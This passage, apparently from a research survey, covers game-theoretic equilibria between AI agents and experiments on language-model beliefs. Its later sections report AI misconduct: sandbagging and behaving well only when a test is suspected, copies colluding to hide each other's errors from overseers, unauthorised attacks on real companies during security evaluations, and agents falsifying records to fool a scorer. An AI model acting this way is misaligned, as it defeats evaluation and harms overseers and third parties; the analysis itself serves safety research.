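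Dependency equilibrium rules out much less. For any x between 0 and 1, the prisoner's dilemma has a dependency equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability x. Each player cooperates with probability (1 + x)/2 if the other cooperates and x/2 if the other defects, so each expects a payoff of 1 + x from either action. In Chicken, mutual yielding is a dependency equilibrium because it gives both drivers 3, more than the 8/3 they get in the mixed Nash equilibrium. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) notes that in typical games, Nash equilibria are isolated points while dependency equilibria form a high-dimensional set. The paper studies an intermediate concept that allows dependence only between players linked in a graph.

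Dependence does not always help. Matching pennies has a dependency equilibrium in which one player wins every round. The loser has no better action because it expects to lose whichever side it picks.

### Copies that have to find out they are copies

Meulemans and colleagues show how cooperation can emerge in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that do not know they are identical. Each agent cares only about the current round, so future rewards give it no reason to cooperate. It gives prior probability a to the hypothesis that the other agent is a copy, and the remaining probability to the hypothesis that both agents' policies are independent random draws from the same list of deterministic policies.

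Suppose both agents have defected so far, and let m be the prior probability that a random policy would have done so. If the agents are copies, this history requires one policy to have defected throughout, which has probability m. If they are independent, it requires two, which has probability m². The agent's current probability that it faces a copy is therefore

$$\frac{a\,m}{a\,m+(1-a)\,m^2}=\frac{a}{a+(1-a)\,m}$$

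Cooperating is better by 1 if the other agent is a copy and worse by 1 if it is not, so the agent cooperates when the probability that the other is a copy exceeds 1/2. This happens when m is below a/(1 − a). For a = 0.3, the threshold for m is 3/7, or about 0.43. The values of m below are illustrative.

| Round | m | Probability of a copy | Both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | Defect |
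| 2 | 0.7 | 38% | Defect |
| 3 | 0.5 | 46% | Defect |
| 4 | 0.4 | 52% | Cooperate |
| 5 | 0.05 | 90% | Cooperate |

From round 5 on, m is the probability that a random policy would have produced the whole history, including the switch to cooperation. Few policies switch in exactly that round, so the switch is strong evidence that the other agent is a copy. Adding rounds cannot raise m, so cooperation continues forever. An agent whose a is above 1/2 would cooperate from the first round.

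The threshold depends on the payoffs. Let G be what both players gain by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and let L be what a player gains by defecting when the other's action is fixed. The agent cooperates when

$$m<\frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{G}{L}$$

Both G and L are 1 here. If L were 2, the threshold for a = 0.3 would fall to 3/14. In some versions of the game, L depends on what the other player does. For example, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone, that threshold is between 3/7 and 6/7, depending on how likely the agent thinks a non-copy is to cooperate next.

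A weaker prior can prevent cooperation forever. Suppose 20% of random policies always defect against a defector, so m never falls below 0.2. An agent with a = 0.1 cooperates only if m is below 1/9, so it never cooperates. The probability it assigns to facing a copy rises to about 36% and stops there, because both hypotheses then predict endless defection and further rounds cannot distinguish between them. The agents are identical, but each gets 1 per round instead of 2 because neither makes the move that would reveal that they are.

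### What the convergence theorem covers

In an infinitely repeated game where all agents see each other's actions and know their own payoffs, Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents eventually play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, meaning that their beliefs are within ε of the true probabilities. The theorem requires that each agent's prior never rule out any of the agent's own actions and that it contain a grain of truth, which must also cover the agent's own policy. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy the grain-of-truth condition with an idealised predictor similar to a reflective oracle.

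If the agents' beliefs are decoupled, so that no agent treats its own action as evidence about the others, the result reduces to the ordinary subjective equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium. If all agents have the same beliefs about the universe, play approaches an embedded equilibrium. The two copies above do have the same beliefs, but this is a much stronger assumption for agents from different developers.

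The theory predicts less when agents also have to learn their rewards or cannot see each other's actions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any combination of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs, because an agent may believe that any deviation would be disastrous. Ordinary subjective equilibrium allows the same behaviour in this setting. For example, an agent could cooperate because it wrongly believes that its move causes the other agent to copy it, and so act just like an embedded agent.

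### The causal theorist's objection

A causal theorist can accept that the copies' choices are correlated and still deny that this is a reason to cooperate, because the agent gets 1 more by defecting whatever the copy does. On this view, the cooperating agent chooses the action that would be good news instead of the one that brings about the better result. Dependency equilibrium looks even more suspicious, because each player's choice seems to depend on the other's, as if in a causal loop. Spohn himself set the idea aside for many years because he doubted that it made sense.

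Spohn replies that correlated actions can have a common cause, so no causal loop is needed. Each player's action results from a state of mind, made up of beliefs, desires and intentions, and the same prior cause may have shaped both players' states of mind. This explains why the choices match, but not why an agent should treat the match as a reason to cooperate. Spohn only sketches the decision theory that would explain this.

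Identical deterministic programs with the same input always make the same choice, so an agent that holds an exact copy's choice fixed while varying its own is considering outcomes that can't happen. This argument is weaker for agents that are merely similar, because all four outcomes are then possible.

Meulemans and colleagues also prove that coupled beliefs predict at least as well as the decoupled beliefs derived from them, averaged over the agent's own prior. A causal decision theorist can accept this result, because she can use what she knows about herself to predict the other agent and then hold that prediction fixed when she compares her actions. Better predictions therefore do not settle the disagreement, which is about how to choose.

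### When the resemblance is false

In the repeated example, an agent that wrongly believes it faces a copy loses little. Suppose the agent with a = 0.3 meets a program that always defects. It cooperates in round 4, gets 0 instead of 1, and learns from the mismatch that the program is not a copy. It then defects in every later round, so its total loss is 1. In a single-round game, an agent has no chance to correct the mistake. If it cooperates because it is 90% sure it faces a copy, and the other program defects, it gets 0 and the defector gets 3. Other programs therefore have a reason to make the agent believe they are copies.

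Two unrelated agents can also keep mistaking each other for copies. Both will then cooperate and get 2 per round. Each expects that if it defected, it would find that the other had defected too, but neither ever defects, so neither tests this. If one started to reason causally, it could get 3 in the next round by defecting.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) points out that even two copies of a language model may behave differently if their numerical precision, surrounding software or instructions differ. To cover partial resemblance, the paper defines a similarity equilibrium for symmetric games. A player considering a change of strategy assumes that each other player will make the same change with probability b. When b is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium, and when b is 1, the players must use the best strategy that they could all share. With the payoffs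 above, defecting from mutual cooperation has an expected payoff of b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b, so mutual cooperation is stable if b is at least 1/2.

Larger groups need much closer resemblance to guarantee payoffs near the best that a shared strategy could achieve. Kundu and colleagues show that, at resemblance level b, each player's equilibrium payoff falls short of that best payoff by at most $R(1-b^{n-1})$, where n is the number of players and R is the difference between a player's highest and lowest payoffs. If R is 3 and b is 0.9, the maximum shortfall is 0.3 with two players and 1.84 with ten.

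### Models told that they face a copy

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether language models behave differently when told that they are playing against themselves. In each of 20 rounds, two models received 10 points each and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. A player got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed, but the two players together earned the most if both contributed everything. GPT-4o was paired with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. Some models were told that the other player was "another AI agent", while others were falsely told that it was the same model as themselves.

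When Long and Teplica instructed both models to prioritise collective welfare, telling each that its opponent was the same model lowered average contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points per round. When both were instructed to maximise their own payoff, contributions rose by 2.0 to 3.3 points according to the results table, although one sentence in the paper describes a fall. Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the rules each round and asking for reasoning. Average differences were now at most 1.3 points, compared with up to 4.2 before. The effect of being told the opponent was the same model therefore depended heavily on the wording and procedure.

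Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a similarity score between 0 and 100% before a single prisoner's dilemma, with ten samples per setting. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in 70% of samples, but never at higher scores. GPT-4o chose partly at random at every score. Without a score, all the models except GPT-4o almost always defected.

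The models' written reasoning suggests a partial explanation, though it may not reflect how they reached their decisions. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent as a decision-maker it could not affect, as a causal theorist would. Other models read the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. They usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect, but sometimes that it would do the opposite of what they did. With the payoffs above, the first assumption favours cooperation when the score is over 50%, and the second only when it is over 75%.

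These responses often had little to do with real similarity. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise. When models judged similarity themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated it highly similar to their own. According to Kundu and colleagues, a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln found that cooperation depended on whether models expected the other to reason as they did, not on whether the two were the same model.

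### Who benefits when copies cooperate

Cooperation between copies can help their users, for example when two delivery agents avoid blocking each other at a narrow bridge, but it can also make customers pay more. In the earlier pricing example, two sellers with the same algorithm charged the monopoly price because their models left out the rival. An evidential seller that knew its rival was a copy would keep charging that price even if it understood the market perfectly, because it would expect the rival to match any price cut.

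Oversight can fail in the same way. Suppose a company has two copies of a model check each other's work, and both have made a serious error. Each model starts with 2 points, gains 1 for reporting the other's error and loses 2 if its own error is reported. Each ends with 2 points if both stay silent and 1 if both report. If only one reports, it ends with 3 and the other with 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the section, with silence as cooperation. Two causal agents would both report, while two evidential agents that knew they were copies would both stay silent. The company could use a different developer's model as the checker, but the two models' choices may still be linked, since Kundu and colleagues cite evidence that models from different laboratories make similar errors and similar strategic choices.

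## How do language-model agents form and use beliefs about each other?

When two models check each other's work, each model's choice may depend on what it expects the other to do. The equilibrium concepts described so far assume that agents have such expectations and act on them. Researchers can test these two assumptions separately in language models by asking whether a model predicts the other player correctly and whether it then chooses the best action given its prediction.

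### Predicting a partner without adapting to it

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models in 144 two-player games in which each player had two actions. The models played each game for ten rounds and saw the payoffs and all earlier moves. GPT-4 did best overall, with 85% of the highest achievable score. It did better in games like the prisoner's dilemma (87%) than in games like the battle of the sexes (80%).

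In the models' version of the battle of the sexes, a player gets 10 points if both choose its favourite option, 7 if both choose the other player's favourite, and 0 if they choose differently. One opponent was a simple program that alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so it matched the program in only half of the rounds and averaged 5 points. It would have averaged 8.5 if it had alternated in step with the program.

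GPT-4 could recognise the pattern. When Akata and colleagues also asked it to predict the program's next move, it was correct from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it only watched the game. It began to alternate, also from round 5, once the prompt told it to predict the program's move before choosing its own. A player that alternates from round 5 earns 71 points over the ten rounds instead of 50. Because a model can predict a pattern without adapting to it, *Position* (2024), a paper on theory-of-mind benchmarks, scores prediction (literal theory of mind) separately from adaptation (functional theory of mind).

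The prediction step also helped people who played with GPT-4. Akata and colleagues recruited 195 participants, who did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. In the battle of the sexes, participants whose partner predicted their move before choosing its own scored about 0.7 points more on average and made the same choice as their partner more often. In the prisoner's dilemma, the step slightly increased mutual cooperation but had no detectable effect on scores.

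GPT-4's beliefs are harder to infer from its play in the prisoner's dilemma. After a program defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, even though the program cooperated in every later round. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the program would behave this way, it defected in every round, which earned the most points. But when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it resumed cooperating. Defecting still earned more points against a program that always cooperated, so a new belief about the program does not by itself explain the change. The prompt may also have changed what GPT-4 was trying to achieve.

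These models had to answer with a single token (a word or part of one), so they could not reason in writing first. Current reasoning models can, and may predict the other player's move without being told to. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what reasoning models can do, but it shows that a model can predict the other player's move correctly and still not play a best response.

### What a model says and what it does

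To check whether a model acts on its beliefs, researchers first have to decide what counts as a belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from the view, summarised by Goldstein and Lederman (2025), that a system has certain beliefs and desires if its actions can be predicted well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view, what the system says about its beliefs is only one piece of evidence about them.

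Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether models' stated probabilities explain their decisions. In four diagnosis tasks with 200 cases each, they asked GPT-5 (at two reasoning settings), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout how likely it was that a patient had some condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, someone who knows that probability should learn nothing more about the patient's condition from the decision.

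An agent in the audit game could fail this test. Suppose it says that every job has a 20% chance of an audit. The true chance is 10% on half of the jobs and 30% on the rest, and the agent takes the shortcut only on the first half. Its decisions depend on a difference in audit rates that its statements leave out. An overseer who relied on the statements would expect it to take the shortcut every time, because the shortcut is the better choice at a 20% audit rate.

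The stated probabilities failed the test in all 16 combinations of model and task, though the failures were usually small for the stronger models. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by 5 to 6% for the others. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a higher stated probability moved a model towards actions that suit a patient with the condition. It clearly did in nine combinations and clearly did not in one, and the other six were inconclusive.

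Kang cites this study as evidence that language models do not maximise expected utility. But a perfect maximiser could also fail the study's test if it misreported its belief, so the study is better evidence that the number a model gives is not the whole belief it acts on. Conversely, Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass the test.

Smolin and Wilder instead infer a belief from many answers. For each of 500 cases in three subject areas, they gave models 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. They assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1 lay behind all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision, their model is

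$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{1-\Pr(\text{yes})}=\alpha+\beta\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Here α sets the level of belief at which the model's answer switches from "no" to "yes", and β sets how sharply it switches. If α is 0 and z is 0.6, the answer is "yes" 60% of the time when β = 1 and 98% of the time when β = 10.

For the most capable models, a z inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, ranking pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. It also worked for instructions worded in ways that Smolin and Wilder had not used in fitting. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability exceeds one third, or told that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, which implies the same threshold. Weaker models were much less predictable. Stated probabilities measured z relatively well, which is compatible with Yamin and colleagues' finding that they are incomplete.

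One of the three subject areas was Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify a hidden enemy among them. The models read transcripts from an ordinary player's point of view and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf. This requires a belief about another agent's role, but not necessarily about what that agent believes. Smolin and Wilder also let a model reason up to a certain point, then had it continue from there several times. Its beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned, so the same model can hold different beliefs about the same opponent in different runs.

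A third source of evidence is the model's internal activity. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's activations. Yamin and colleagues point out that researchers usually have to label the training examples for such probes, so the result may partly reflect those labels instead of the model's own belief. A probe may also detect information that the model does not use when it makes decisions.

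A model's statements, actions and activations can give different estimates of its beliefs. Suppose its stated probability of an audit is 20%, its actions fit a probability of 30%, and a probe of its activations gives 40%. The 30% estimate is the most useful for forecasting its play. An overseer checking for deception would want to know why the three differ.

### From beliefs to choices

A model with the right beliefs may still choose badly. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared how 20 models and 360 people chose between pairs of gambles. They used three basic pairs and varied the order of the options, whether the gambles were framed as gains or losses, and whether the chooser had to explain the choice. They measured how closely each model's choices matched those of an agent that always maximises expected payoff.

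The models that reason before answering (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations between 0.86 and 1 with the expected-utility maximiser. The conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) had correlations below 0.5. People had a correlation of only 0.14, probably because the gambles were chosen to bring out human departures from maximisation. Kang's summary, that language models depart substantially from maximisation, therefore applies mainly to the conversational models.

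Even in that group, a low correlation is not enough to show that a model does not maximise expected utility. A risk-averse agent may prefer a certain $50 to a 70% chance of $100 and still maximise expected utility, if it values the second $50 much less than the first. But risk aversion cannot explain why the conversational models often changed their choice when the options were reordered. Reordering hardly affected the reasoning models.

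When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes, all the models chose less like the maximiser. The change was modest for most reasoning models and large for conversational ones. This matters for repeated games, because an agent usually sees another agent's past moves and not the probabilities behind them.

Models may also have goals other than the ones they are given. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites another study by Yamin and colleagues, which found that models tend to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting those a user specifies. An analyst who computes an equilibrium from the payoff table in the prompt may therefore be solving a different game from the one the model is playing.

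### Measuring depth of reasoning

Experiments on beliefs about beliefs often use level-k reasoning, in which each level best-responds to the one below. However, different levels may choose the same action. In the audit game, the best responses repeat after four steps, so a single choice does not show how far the agent reasoned. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) designed games in which each level within the tested range has its own action. They also changed familiar games so that models could not recall the published solution.

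In one game, five players sit in a ring and each asks for between 1 and 20 points. A player gets a bonus of 10 for asking for exactly 3 less than the neighbour on the left, and a bonus of 3 for asking for exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right. A level-0 player asks for 20, level 1 asks for 17, level 2 for 14 and level 3 for 11. At level 4 the best request jumps to 18 because aiming for the second bonus now yields more points, so a model cannot get the right answer by subtracting 3 each time. No request repeats until level 10.

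Zhang and Sarkar tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro against opponents from level 0 to level 9. When the prompt described the opponent's level, the models generally reasoned to the right depth, and their actions matched their written reasoning. Their mistakes came from taking the wrong number of reasoning steps, not from miscalculating best responses.

Accuracy fell sharply, by different amounts in different games, when the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. In the noisiest histories, the opponent's best action was at most 2.7 times as likely as its worst, while in the clearest it was about 22,000 times as likely. Accuracy fell even with the clearest histories, where the moves reliably identify the level. Models did better when their written reasoning explicitly addressed how the opponent was thinking.

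Some evidence suggests that models can learn from an opponent's moves. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses short programs to describe how people and Gemini 2.5 Pro play. The program for Gemini models its opponent in a more sophisticated way than the program for people does. However, these programs summarise behaviour and may not resemble the model's own computation.

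### Opponents described as people or as AI systems

In a common guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players guess 50 on average, a level-1 player, who expects the others to be level 0, guesses 33. A level-2 player, who expects the others to be level 1, guesses 22. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. In an experiment reported in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both guessed 50, ignoring the other players' reasoning.

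Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave the game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model played 50 times against each of three types of opponent, described to it as humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you". In 21 of the models, including o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, guesses clearly differed between human and AI opponents, with a median of 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. The other seven were mostly older or smaller models.

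A guess of 20 is sensible if people guess between 22 and 33, as they most often do. But the models were too confident in other AI systems. Kim's figures imply that the 28 models averaged roughly 9 when told they faced other AI models, so the best guess against that whole group was about 6, not 0. No model could discover this, because the game had one round and no real opponents. The choice of 0 may depend on the prompt's wording, which Kim gives as "other AI models" in one place and "advanced AI models" in another.

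Kim interprets these differences as self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models had learned how people usually play this game and expected AI systems to be more logical. Describing the opponents as similar to the model made little further difference. It lowered the median guess in only eight of the 21 models, although it lowered the mean in 20. The results still show that a few words about the opponent can change a model's forecast, even when the model has no evidence from play.

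### High prices and the beliefs behind them

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in 2024 that language-model agents competing as sellers set prices above the Nash level. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists their study among those that compare agents with a theoretical benchmark but not with a human group. Kang cites their work and a 2025 study by Agrawal and colleagues as showing that such outcomes depend on prompt wording and on whether the agents can communicate. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) also describes a tendency towards tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

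Sellers with different beliefs can charge the same high price. In the earlier example, two sellers charged the monopoly price of 6 because their models of demand left out the rival. A seller with a correct model of the market could also charge 6 because it expected undercutting to start a price war. An experimenter could distinguish the two kinds of seller by guaranteeing each one that its rival will charge 6 whatever happens. The seller that expected a price war should then undercut its rival, while the seller that ignores its rival should keep charging 6.

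### Two descriptions of one game

None of these experiments gives two agents conflicting descriptions of the same game. Kim changed the description of the opponent, and Kang hid the payoffs but gave both players the same expectations. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) comes closer in its theory, but its experiments use guessing games and vary how much game theory the agents are supposed to know. In their survey of hypergames, Trencsenyi and colleagues call misalignment between agents an unexplored opportunity.

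The audit game would allow a direct test. An experimenter could tell the operator that an audit saves her 4 but tell the agent that it saves her only 2. In the earlier example, this mistake led the agent to take the shortcut on half of the jobs and the operator to audit all of them. Each round, the experimenter could ask the agent what audit rate it expects and what it thinks the operator stands to lose. Its answers would show whether it corrects its view of her payoffs, decides that she is irrational, or only raises its forecast, and its choices would show whether it acts on those answers.

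### Which equilibrium concepts fit

Recursive best response and level-k models fit the evidence best when a capable language model has been told how its opponent reasons. With that information, the language models in Zhang and Sarkar's study could follow a long chain of best responses. Predictions from recursive best response and level-k models are still fragile in games like the audit game, where a miscount of two steps reverses the agent's choice.

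Nash equilibrium requires agents to forecast each other's actions accurately and to best respond to those forecasts. When playing against other AI models, 12 of Kim's models typically made the equilibrium guess, but it was not a best response to what the 28 models did. Self-confirming and subjective equilibrium allow agents to be wrong about actions that no one takes, but require them to be right about what they regularly observe. Zhang and Sarkar found that models misjudged opponents whose past moves were informative, so language models may not meet this requirement. Kang's agents did better when a surrounding program compared the candidate policies, so these equilibrium concepts may fit a model with such a program better than a model on its own.

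Berk-Nash equilibrium allows persistent forecast errors, but only if the agent uses the best-fitting hypothesis from a particular set. The experiments do not identify such a set for any language model. Without one, an analyst could explain almost any error by choosing the hypotheses after seeing the error.

Exact best response is also too strict for models that choose partly at random. Quantal response equilibrium relaxes it by making better actions more likely but not certain. In a common version, an agent that expects an audit rate of a takes the shortcut with probability

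$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(1-4a)}}$$

where λ measures how strongly it responds to differences in expected utility. At an audit rate of 20%, an exact maximiser always takes the shortcut, while an agent with λ = 5 takes it 73% of the time. In equilibrium, each player's forecast takes the other's randomness into account. This fits the gradual link between belief and choice that Smolin and Wilder found in weaker models, but it still assumes that forecasts are correct.

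None of these concepts explains why a model's choice would depend on the order of the options in the prompt, since reordering them changes neither the model's payoffs nor its information about the other player. An analyst could treat the order as a private signal, as in subjective correlated equilibrium. Two agents whose prompts come from the same template would then receive the same signal, and their choices could be correlated even if neither had any belief about the other.

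## What if an AI system and its evaluator believe they are in different games?

Developers test an AI system to predict what it will do in real use. In the evaluation game of Foxabbott and colleagues, the system knows that a human is testing it but is wrong about what she is looking for and what she can see. A system may also have to work out whether it is being tested. It can behave well only during tests if it recognises them, and if it mistakes real use for a test, it can treat its actions as an exercise and do real damage.

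### What a passed test shows

Suppose a system gains 1 from some kind of misconduct in real use but loses 4 if it does the same thing in a test, because its developer then retrains it. If it thinks it is in a test with probability p, misconduct is worth

$$(1-p)-4p=1-5p$$

The system therefore behaves well when it thinks a test is at least 20% likely (assuming it behaves well when indifferent). With a gain of G and a loss of L, the threshold is G/(G + L).

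| Probability of a test, as judged during tests | The same, as judged during use | Conduct in tests | Conduct in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Good | Bad |
| 90% | 30% | Good | Good |
| 15% | 15% | Bad | Bad |

In the first row, the system passes every test and then misbehaves throughout its use. A system with no interest in misconduct would also pass every test, so an evaluator who was 50% sure that the system was safe should still be 50% sure afterwards. The second row shows that a system can recognise tests without making them misleading, as long as both beliefs are above the threshold. But the system then behaves well in use only because it suspects a test and, as with untested deterrence, may stop once it learns more.

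Beliefs as far apart as 90% and 10% require good clues. Suppose one task in ten is a test, and some feature of the prompt appears in 90% of tests and 10% of real tasks. A system that sees the feature thinks a test is 50% likely and behaves well. When the feature is absent, it puts the probability at about 1% and misbehaves. It therefore fails the 10% of tests that lack the feature, and an evaluator who runs 50 independent tests has a 99.5% chance of catching it.

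The threshold model assumes that the system wants something that misconduct achieves, cares about what happens after the test, and has no objection to misconduct as such. If such an objection lowers its payoff from misconduct by more than 1, the system behaves well whatever it believes. If it cares only about its score on the current task, the threat of retraining has no effect, and it may cheat in tests to get a better score.

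*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the system only has to act as if it were reasoning consciously about this. In one of the paper's examples, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode. In another, researchers evolving digital organisms tried to prevent fast replication by checking for it in certain episodes, but the organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the others.

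### Do models recognise tests?

Kovařík and colleagues describe an early example in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 took a biology test after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, the model first planned to give some wrong answers, then decided that the real test might be whether it would do so, and submitted the correct ones. This resembles the evaluation game because the model's plan changed with its view of what the test was for. A single transcript cannot show how often this happens. In 2025, Kovařík and colleagues considered models' scores on situational awareness benchmarks unimpressive but expected them to improve.

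In March 2026, the independent evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) recommended deeper study of evaluation awareness, which it defines as an AI system detecting that it is in an evaluation. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In the threshold model, a record of real use is better evidence than test results because it comes from the situation the evaluator wants to predict, though it includes only the misconduct that someone notices.

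Later in 2026, Anthropic put two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulated version of a real security incident. The models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. This is the opposite of the threshold model, in which an AI behaves well when it believes it is being tested. The models' correct statements are only weak evidence that they can recognise tests, because a model may also describe a real environment as simulated.

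### Real targets in security exercises

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open.

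| Model | What it took its target to be, according to its written reasoning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | A real company that was part of the exercise | It obtained credentials and accessed several hundred rows of company data |
| **Claude Mythos 5** | Part of a simulation | 15 real systems ran its malicious software, and it got into a security company's infrastructure |
| **Internal research model** | Part of a simulation, until it realised the target was real | It broke into one company's application, then stopped |

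Anthropic at first explained the attacks mainly by the models' false belief that the real systems they reached were part of the exercise. In a later assessment, it said that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. It had since rerun the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence, since changing a model's belief should change its conduct if the belief explains that conduct.

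Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The model knew that the company was real but wrongly believed it was a permitted target, and it almost never tried to check.

The evidence suggests that Mythos 5 was not simply mistaken about its environment. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same outputs without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system.

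The internal research model is the clearest case of a mistaken belief that mattered, because it spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real. Even so, most of the evidence it had gathered pointed to a real internet, and it continued the attack in most reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

Anthropic identifies two failings in these incidents, biased reasoning and recklessness. A variant of the threshold model separates them. Suppose the model assigns a value of 1 to completing the exercise and −H to harming real people. It attacks if r, its estimate of the probability that the target is real, is below 1/H. Biased reasoning makes r lower than the evidence supports, while recklessness means H is low. If H is 10, the model stops once r exceeds 10%, but if H is 1.05, it stops only when r exceeds about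 95%. The reruns suggest a low H for Mythos 5, because r seems to have risen without changing what the model did.

### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing them on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible to solve in the intended way. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were doing something unintended. METR saw no agent conclude that the attack was an intended part of its task.

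The agents were mistaken about how OpenAI would score them. They had found a way to work out the secret answer for any task, but thought that a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject answers obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI used no such check, so submitting the answers would have been enough. Hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool the scorer they imagined, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that scorer worked. Each agent stopped running after it submitted an answer, which made it hard to learn that nobody was checking.

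In the earlier audit examples, the agent stayed honest because it falsely believed that audits took place. Here, the agents' false belief that they were being monitored discouraged a simple form of cheating but led them to attempt a more harmful one.

METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the very long transcripts, and warned that the model's summaries might be too charitable. It also based its findings about what the agents understood on automated scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so some agents may have seen the attack differently.

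### Mistake or deception?

A standard definition of deception is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one does not hold oneself. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) takes its definitions of belief, intention and deception in causal games from earlier work. These definitions refer only to an agent's behavior. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to another policy when that outcome is guaranteed anyway.

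In the paper's example, a defender is usually strong but sometimes weak. An attacker sees only whether the defender stands firm or retreats, and attacks only after a retreat, so the defender always stands firm. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the defender would choose the honest policy of retreating when weak. By standing firm, the defender therefore intends to prevent an attack.

In the evaluation game, a high-capability system that reports "low" intends to get deployed, because it would have no reason to lie if deployment were certain. But the human can see its capability, so she does not form a false belief, and the system has only attempted to deceive her.

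The agents in the Hugging Face incident also attempted deception. They planned to make the scorer believe that they had obtained their answers legitimately, which they knew was false. Agents had falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, all in small-scale trials. But OpenAI had no scorer that read transcripts, so the agents had nothing to deceive.

It is less clear whether Mythos 5 was deceptive. When Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning, the reasoning in the Mythos 5 transcript led the monitor to believe, falsely, that the environment was simulated. This was deception only if Mythos 5 did not share that belief and intended to mislead. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, so what it said depended partly on its audience. But analysis of its internal activity gave only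 weak evidence that it was less certain than it claimed, and Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal its actions.

### Realistic tests

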